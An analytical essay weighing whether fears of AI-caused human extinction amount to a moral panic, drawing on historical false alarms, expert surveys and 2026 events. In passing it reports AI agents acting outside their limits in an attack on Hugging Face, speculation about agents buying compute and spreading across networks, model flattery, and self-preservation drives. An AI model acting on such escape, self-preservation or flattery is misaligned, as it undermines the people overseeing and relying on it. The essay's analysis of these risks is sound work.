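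Ben Landau-Taylor makes the argument more carefully in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026). He dates the first popular fear that technology would destroy civilisation to the years after the First World War. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through air attack. Clement Attlee, a later prime minister, wanted to put civil aviation under international control. Bombers did destroy whole cities in the Second World War, but civilisation survived. Landau-Taylor estimates that the war killed about 7% of Europe's people, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War in the seventeenth century.

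He finds the same pattern in later fears of radioactive fallout, overpopulation, pollution and global warming. First, intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, usually with sound logic. Some of them then give a vivid account of how it could happen within a decade or two. They attach careful qualifications, which activists and journalists drop. After twenty or thirty years people lose interest, even though no one has refuted the original argument.

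Landau-Taylor's AI example is *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Many readers took the title as a prediction, so the group added a note saying that 2027 had been only their single most likely year for AGI and that their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2032. Landau-Taylor rightly observes that such caution also protects forecasters from ever being publicly proved wrong, which will affect how people remember today's forecasts if nothing happens.

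But people solved several of the problems he counts as failed apocalypses. He says himself that most wealthy countries made industry filter and treat its waste in the 1970s, and that manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. A forecast of what would happen if nobody acted isn't proved wrong when people act. He also accepts that each prediction needs its own technical assessment, which is more than Lewis allows.

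The larger problem with both lists is how their makers chose the cases. A list of panics leaves out the warnings that came true, because nobody calls those panics. It would therefore consist of false alarms even if most warnings in history had been correct.

Scott Alexander answered the argument on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, after someone compared fear of AI with an old fear of coffee. He listed dangers that people had worried about too little, including tobacco, lead in petrol and the opioid OxyContin. He wrote that anyone arguing from past panics would have to establish that people panic over nothing more often than they ignore real dangers, and he doubted that anybody had done this.

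He then found the same mistake on his own side, in a story Stuart Russell likes to tell. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that a great expert can be wrong about what is impossible, but not that experts are usually wrong, and some things they call impossible, such as perpetual motion machines, really are impossible.

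In *The doomers were right*, algon33 argues more boldly that many of the warnings people now laugh at were accurate. Machines did put textile workers out of work, and coffee houses did help revolutionaries to organise. The point about textile workers is a good answer to Lewis, who treats fear of automation as wrong in every instance. New jobs appeared, but often not for the people who had lost the old ones. But the post goes too far in counting a warning as right if any part of it came true. By that standard, almost every alarm in history was right, including some that predicted the end of society.

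### How often are warnings right?

Some warnings about technology were right, but governments took decades to act on them. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers' lungs, but Britain did not ban the last types of asbestos until 1999. Public health experts warned against lead in petrol in 1925, after workers who made the additive had died, but American officials let sales continue. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

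The ozone layer is a more encouraging case. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in a paper that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet observed the damage, and manufacturers called the idea speculative. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to cut CFC production.

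Berg's letter about recombinant DNA appeared in 1974, within a month of Molina and Rowland's paper on chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer. In both cases, respected scientists warned of harm that nobody had yet observed. Molina and Rowland turned out to be right, while Berg's concerns turned out to be mostly wrong. A reader at the time would have had to examine the chemistry and the biology to tell the difference, because neither the history of earlier alarms nor the kind of people giving the warnings would have revealed it.

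The closest thing to the count Alexander asked for concerns regulation. In 2001 the European Environment Agency, an EU body, published a report on warnings that authorities had ignored. Its closing chapter, *Twelve late lessons*, explains that the agency asked contributors when the first credible scientific warning of each hazard had appeared and what regulators had done about it. The editors also invited industry representatives to suggest cases in which a government had acted on a danger that turned out not to exist, but they received no suitable examples.

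For a second report, in 2013, Hansen and Tickner searched for such cases themselves. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, they collected 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms and compared each with reviews by bodies such as the World Health Organization. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted to reduce the risk and later evidence had shown, with at least "high confidence", that the risk didn't exist.

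| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | About a third | Acid rain |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | About a third | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| No regulation, other risks overlooked, or a trade-off between two risks | About 25 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms were a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on using radiation to kill germs in food, and a plan to plant extra maize in case a crop disease came back.

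The swine flu scare of 1976 is a good example of a false alarm that was still reasonable. In January of that year a new flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and in the experience of the time every new strain had led to a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford committed $135 million to vaccinating the whole country. About 40 million people were vaccinated, but the epidemic never came, and the campaign caused some deaths. Hansen and Tickner think the decision was still defensible, given what officials knew. However, they report that the committee behind the plan never openly discussed one member's suggestion to stockpile the vaccine until the danger was clearer.

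Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced", but finding four false alarms in 88 cases isn't enough to support that. Their definition excludes scares that never led to regulation, so the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism does not count as a false alarm, although large studies have found no link. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier version of the study for labelling risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. He wrote that the researchers had in some cases treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements. Hansen and Tickner accept that other people might sort the cases differently.

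The review therefore doesn't show what share of all warnings come true. Measuring that would require a complete list of warnings, compiled before anyone knew how they would turn out. But the review considerably weakens Lewis's kind of argument. Critics had put forward all 88 cases as false alarms, and about a third were real dangers. Even if Cox is right about many of those, people who compile lists of panics are evidently not very good at recognising false alarms.

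### What survivors can't see

Lists of past alarms are also limited as evidence about extinction warnings, because nobody would be alive to record one that came true. Every such warning in our history has failed, but that would be so whether the dangers were imaginary or we were very lucky. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If he was right, it was reasonable to expect a nuclear war that October, even though none came.

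Scientists estimate the danger from asteroids and supervolcanoes by counting past impacts and eruptions. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that such counts systematically underestimate the danger, because we could exist only on a planet that had escaped the worst of these events.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas disagrees. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, imagines a planet where each generation faces a chance P of a supervolcanic eruption, and life has a chance Q of surviving each one. Someone in the *n*th generation finds evidence of *k* eruptions, none of them fatal. The probability of this history is proportional to

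P<sup>k</sup> × (1 − P)<sup>n−k</sup> × Q<sup>k</sup>

The last term doesn't contain P, so it doesn't affect which value of P fits the history best. The best estimate is still *k* divided by *n*, as it would be for someone counting heads in a series of coin tosses.

Survivors tend to see fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest, because planets with many eruptions are more likely to have lost all life. For the same reason, life's long survival is evidence that eruptions are rare. These two effects cancel each other out, and Thomas argues that people who worry about the first have neglected the second.

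His argument seems right, so our survival is some evidence that a danger is small. How strong that evidence is depends on how long we have been exposed to the danger. People have lived with nuclear weapons for about 80 years. If the chance of a nuclear war that killed everyone had been 5% a year, we would have had less than a 2% chance of surviving this long, so the risk was probably lower than that. A risk of 1% a year would have given us a 45% chance, so we can't rule that out. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so we have no comparable record of living with it.

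## Is "moral panic" the right description?

People who call the extinction warnings a panic usually want few new government rules for AI. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) argues that terrifying language pushes politicians towards strict rules that could prevent useful inventions. The Abundance Institute, an American think tank that favours new technology, published the paper, and Barkley directs its public policy work.

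They define a technopanic as "intense public, political, and academic responses" to new media or technologies, a definition Thierer first used in 2013. This definition would also cover a correct alarm if the response were intense enough. They accept that AI can pose real threats and that many of its critics argue calmly. They object to "fear appeals and threat inflation", and the claim that threats are inflated needs evidence.

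Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors list four signs that a piece of writing reflects the technopanic mentality. Such writing describes godlike machines or the end times, keeps mentioning films such as *The Terminator*, demands sweeping controls and ignores the drawbacks of those controls. These signs can identify a one-sided article, but an article about nuclear war in 1962 could have shown most of them and still been right about the danger. Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors also wrote that existential risk "gets most of the attention", but the count by Allaham and colleagues contradicts this.

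Lind (2026) revives the label in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, where he argues that governments should rely mainly on existing law, with some changes. He says there is no "one" AI, only a tool with different uses in medicine, commerce or defence, so regulators should deal with each use separately. The comparison in his headline is awkward. Covid-19 killed millions of people, so a "Covid panic" can only mean that governments reacted badly to a real danger. Lind makes that more modest complaint in his subheading, "Rushed regulation is bad regulation". Existing law also works largely by punishing companies after they cause harm, which would not help if the harm were human extinction.

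### Four criteria that a justified alarm could also meet

Concern about AI is high, whatever people think of the extinction claim. In an October 2026 poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers, so the concern is only partly about losing control of AI.

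Hostility is harder to judge because the debate has three possible folk devils. The obvious one is the AI companies, whose leaders few Americans trust. But the companies are rich and well connected, and Cohen thought a full moral panic needed a target with little power to answer back. The second is the machines, though nobody can isolate or stigmatise a computer program as magistrates and newspapers did the Mods and Rockers. The third is people who warn of extinction, whom opponents call "doomers". Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors accuse them of trying to terrify the public, so people who complain of a panic can create a folk devil too.

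In 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was among the industry insiders who blamed "doomers" and their rhetoric, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *AI doomsday projections*. One attack can't show how widespread such hostility is. Lehane was making a claim about the attacker's motive, and he works for a company that many of the people he blamed want to restrain. Even if fear of extinction motivated the attacker, that wouldn't show whether the fear is justified.

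Consensus is only partial. Large majorities in both American parties agree that AI could threaten humanity, but they disagree about who is to blame and what to do. Experts are divided too. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people who work on or study AI and found two clusters of belief. One group sees AI as a tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves. The other expects advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

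Attention to the claim has been volatile. Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors trace the first surge from a Google engineer's claim in June 2022 that a chatbot was sentient, through the open letters of 2023, to a *Time* cover that June reading "THE END OF HUMANITY". Governments had lost much of their interest by early 2025. The warnings returned to the front pages in September 2026, when Paul Christiano said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

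But public concern in YouGov's polls hardly changed between the end of 2023 and mid-2025, and Dubèl and colleagues found no sign of a panic over ChatGPT in the Netherlands. Both surges also followed something new, first ChatGPT and then AI agents that broke into other companies' systems. A surge that later fades is not necessarily a panic, since sales of flood insurance also rise after a flood and then fall. The testing institutes that governments set up after the first surge have also lasted, and Cohen thought a concern that became established in institutions should be called something other than a moral panic.

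### What AI researchers think

Whether "moral panic" is the right description depends on whether the alarm is out of proportion to the danger, and testing that requires a measure of the danger that doesn't come from the alarm itself. The answer depends heavily on the probability of extinction. If AI had a 5% chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected death toll would be 400 million, about five times that of the Second World War, and the disclosure laws and testing institutes governments have so far created would look like a very mild response. If the chance were one in a million, the expected toll would be 8,000, and a worldwide halt to AI development would be hard to justify.

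The 5% figure comes from the best-known survey of AI researchers, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023, they surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. In the later survey that Alexander cites, over half did.

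| Survey | Who answered | What they were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | 1,321 of the 2,778 researchers | The probability that AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Survey cited by Alexander, 2024 | 1,580 researchers, mostly academics | The probability of a similar outcome | Over half said at least 10% |
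| O'Donovan and colleagues, summer 2024 | 3,718 researchers | What one thing most worries you about AI? | 3% named existential risk |
| Field, published 2025 | 111 researchers, engineers and students | Whether they agreed with statements about AI | 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks; 43% thought such risks were overstated |

The mean in the first row is three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of the answers ran from 0 to 70%. The answers vary too much for the median to be treated as a measurement of the risk. Concern about the risk is still not necessarily a panic, since people would reasonably stay off a bridge if engineers disagreed this much about whether it would collapse.

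Critics have attacked both the sample and the question. The AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell, who ignored her invitation to take part, suggested in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such a survey attracts junior people and people keen to have their voices heard. This bias probably affects the result less than it might seem. If researchers who give extinction at least a 10% chance were three times as likely to reply as everyone else, and made up 40% of those who replied, they would still be about 18% of all researchers.

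Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist, made a more serious objection in the same article. He doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis". A researcher can know a great deal about training image classifiers and still have no good way to estimate the chance of human extinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts have no track record on AGI forecasts and that their answers depend heavily on wording. For example, Grace's respondents gave a median date for the full automation of labour that was more than 69 years later than their date for machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person.

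Some of the experts' forecasts about capability can already be checked. In a 2025 survey that the same paper cites, a quarter of experts gave AI only a 30% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a famous set of mathematical problems, by 2040. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 solved one. This suggests that many experts underestimated how fast AI would improve, but it is little evidence about whether people can control AI.

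O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, criticise the Grace survey for treating respondents as if they had privileged access to the future. They also note that the organisation behind it, AI Impacts, focuses on existential risk. They asked researchers to describe their biggest worry in their own words. The most common answer was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse and misinformation. More researchers named hype (5.1%) than existential risk.

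O'Donovan and colleagues' 3% is compatible with the 5% median because it measures priority, not probability. Someone who thinks extinction has a 5% chance may well worry more about fraud, which is certain to happen. They also put "alignment and control" in a separate category, which accounted for another 4% of answers, so fear of losing control was somewhat more common than the 3% suggests. They give their response rate as 7.6%, counting everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* puts that survey's rate at about 4%, compared with 15% for its own.

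Field found that the least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with the arguments for AI risk. For example, 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that a system with almost any goal has reason to stay switched on and gain resources. Perhaps more of them would worry if they knew the arguments, or perhaps people read about the danger because they already find it plausible. Field recruited most of the safety researchers in the sample through a fellowship on AI safety, so their familiarity and concern are not surprising.

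Kauk asked 241 AI models the Grace survey's question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Kauk warns that the answers probably reflect the models' training data, which may include published surveys. A student who asks ten chatbots about the risk could therefore easily mistake one repeated human estimate for ten separate opinions.

Insiders often give higher estimates, but these differ in the timeframes and conditions they assume. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites an estimate of about 50%, with no date, from Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk at 70% within three years, but only if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams's figure depends partly on what governments do, so a new law could lower it without any change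 in the technology.

The surveys don't provide the independent measure needed to apply the label, but they do show that the fear isn't confined to an ill-informed public or to people who work for AI companies. Researchers also want some of the same things as the public. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

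### Are the arguments any better than the numbers?

If nobody can measure the danger directly, the next best option is to examine the reasoning behind the claim. Bareis and colleagues did this for 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, which they found in two academic databases in September 2024. At least two of the three researchers read each paper.

Bareis and colleagues found many bold claims with little support. Some papers assumed that AI would become conscious. Others gave precise probabilities for events that nobody knows how to model. One paper proposed that language-based agents could reduce the chance of a catastrophe to about 0.05%, while another argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make the papers seem more objective than their reasoning justifies.

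They also found that almost none of the papers discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, investment and politics. One exception was a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, which argued that physical limits and falling research productivity would slow any runaway improvement. Their criticism is fair, because a superintelligence that needs a new generation of chips can't arrive until those chips exist.

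The review is weaker evidence about the danger itself. It covered only work in the two databases, although much technical work on AI safety appears first as preprints or company reports. The main argument for extinction does not assume consciousness, so refuting the papers that assume it leaves that argument unaffected. Bareis and colleagues also write that nobody can prove or disprove these futures, only judge how plausible they are. If they are right, nobody can prove that the fear is disproportionate.

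### The signs that were missing in 2025

At the end of November 2025, El Louadi argued more directly against the danger. He divided the extinction argument into three steps: AI that keeps improving itself, AI with strategic awareness of its own, and lethal goals that developers can't correct. He concluded that nobody had observed any of them in the sixty years since the mathematician I. J. Good first described an "intelligence explosion".

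The strongest part of his argument was his evidence on self-improvement. People had designed every major advance of the previous few years, and AI had improved as companies spent more on it, with no sudden acceleration. He also pointed to diminishing returns. Annual spending on research and development had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But a test with a maximum score of 100 exaggerates this effect, since a model that already scores 90 can't gain another 16 points.

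El Louadi was less convincing about goals. AI models often flatter their users, and he took this as a sign of deference, the opposite of a desire for power. But training that rewards answers people like can produce flattery that developers didn't intend, which is a mild case of the problem the warnings describe. He was right that nobody had seen a lethal case, but if people waited for an extinction before believing in the risk, it would be too late to prevent it.

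### What changed in 2026

The first of El Louadi's links now looks less remote. The AI company employees who asked in July 2026 for ways to pace development wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". The signatories, who included the chief scientists of OpenAI and the start-up Thinking Machines, saw a real risk that AI would improve faster than people could understand or control it.

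This is testimony about what the companies expect, and "close to automating" is still some way from a machine that improves itself without help. People still set the aims and pay for the computers. METR's assessment of Anthropic doesn't show how close the companies are, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. Still, the signatories were well placed to know if AI was doing little useful research. El Louadi's description of the models as "narrow" is hard to defend after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

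AI agents also acted outside their limits, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, then described how agents might go further by earning money, buying their own computing power and spreading across networks, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Such self-supporting agents are still a prediction, but Ball called a genuine loss of control "entirely possible if we do not act".

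The incident is good evidence that developers can't always keep their systems within the limits they set. It is weaker evidence that the systems would try to take power from people, because software can escape control without having any strategy. In 1988 a student's program spread across the early internet much faster than he intended and disabled thousands of computers. The Hugging Face attack is more worrying because hundreds of agents worked together on it. But people discovered the attack and could still pause the work, so it was not the permanent loss of control that the warnings describe.

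El Louadi argued that the long absence of warning signs should make people more sceptical. By the same reasoning, people should be less sceptical now that some of those signs have appeared. How much less depends on whether such incidents would also be common if AI stayed controllable, and nobody has enough experience with these systems to know.

This evidence doesn't show whether fear of extinction from AI exceeds the danger or is proportionate to it, so critics have not shown that it is a moral panic. The term better fits some smaller episodes in which anyone can compare a claim with its source. Reporters who announced that conscious software was about to kill everyone exaggerated what the researchers had said, and so did the blogger who changed Hubinger's "next decade" to "this decade".

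### A risk society

The Canadian sociologist Sheldon Ungar offered another way to describe such fears in "Moral Panic versus the Risk Society" (2001). He argued that "moral panic" suited alarms about deviant groups but not the newer fears of nuclear, chemical and environmental harm. He took the term *risk society* from the German sociologist Ulrich Beck, who argued in the 1980s that modern industry creates hazards that cross borders and that people often can't detect for themselves. Radiation is the standard example, since someone standing in a contaminated field needs an expert with an instrument to detect it.

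In Clacton, the case Cohen studied, the authorities and the press turned on a group of young people. After a nuclear accident, the public is more likely to turn on the company and the officials who said the plant was safe, who then try to blame each other. Ungar also thought disproportionality was a poor test for hazards of this kind, because scientists disagree about how large the hazards are.

This description suits the AI warnings better than "moral panic" does. The suspicion falls on powerful companies, and the public depends on experts, many of whom work for those companies, to learn what the systems can do. The description also explains why people have argued for years without agreeing on a villain.

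The idea of a risk society doesn't explain why the makers of AI give some of the loudest warnings. Asbestos and lead companies mostly played down the harm their products did. We also can't use the idea to judge how large a particular hazard is. Fear of recombinant DNA would have fitted Ungar's description quite well in 1974, and most of that danger turned out not to exist.

### Hype or apocalyptic religion?

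Hype, including Belsunces Gonçalves's "deep hype", explains why a company might talk up the dangers of its own product, which the idea of a risk society leaves out. But it doesn't explain why Bengio warns of those dangers, or why campaigners want to ban the product. Calling the warnings hype also implies that AI can do less than its makers claim, which has become harder to defend as AI has grown more capable.

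In his 2008 article "Apocalyptic AI", the scholar of religion Robert Geraci wrote about Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, two technologists who expected people to escape their mortal bodies by moving their minds into machines. Geraci saw a resemblance to ancient Jewish and Christian writings in which God replaces a corrupt world with a perfect one and gives the faithful new bodies. He was mainly interested in AI's promise of paradise.

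*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) applies the comparison to people who fear AI. In this reading, superintelligence is the Antichrist, mass unemployment is the time of trials, and the researcher who makes AI safe is the saviour. The comparison helps explain why the story is so gripping, and why hope of paradise and fear of destruction so often appear together. It also explains why a few experts can seem to their followers to control everyone's fate.

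The parallel with religious apocalypse is loose. In religious apocalypses the faithful are usually saved, but in Yudkowsky and Soares's account everyone dies, including the people who gave the warning. To fit the religious pattern, Thelot combines the paradise that AI's promoters predict with the catastrophe that its critics predict, although many of the critics don't expect a paradise.

Thelot also concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". That doesn't follow, because a real danger can resemble an old story. Nuclear war, for example, was a real danger even though many people described it in the language of the Book of Revelation. Ancient anxieties also can't explain why Hinton and Bengio began to warn the public only in 2023, after AI had improved much faster than they expected.
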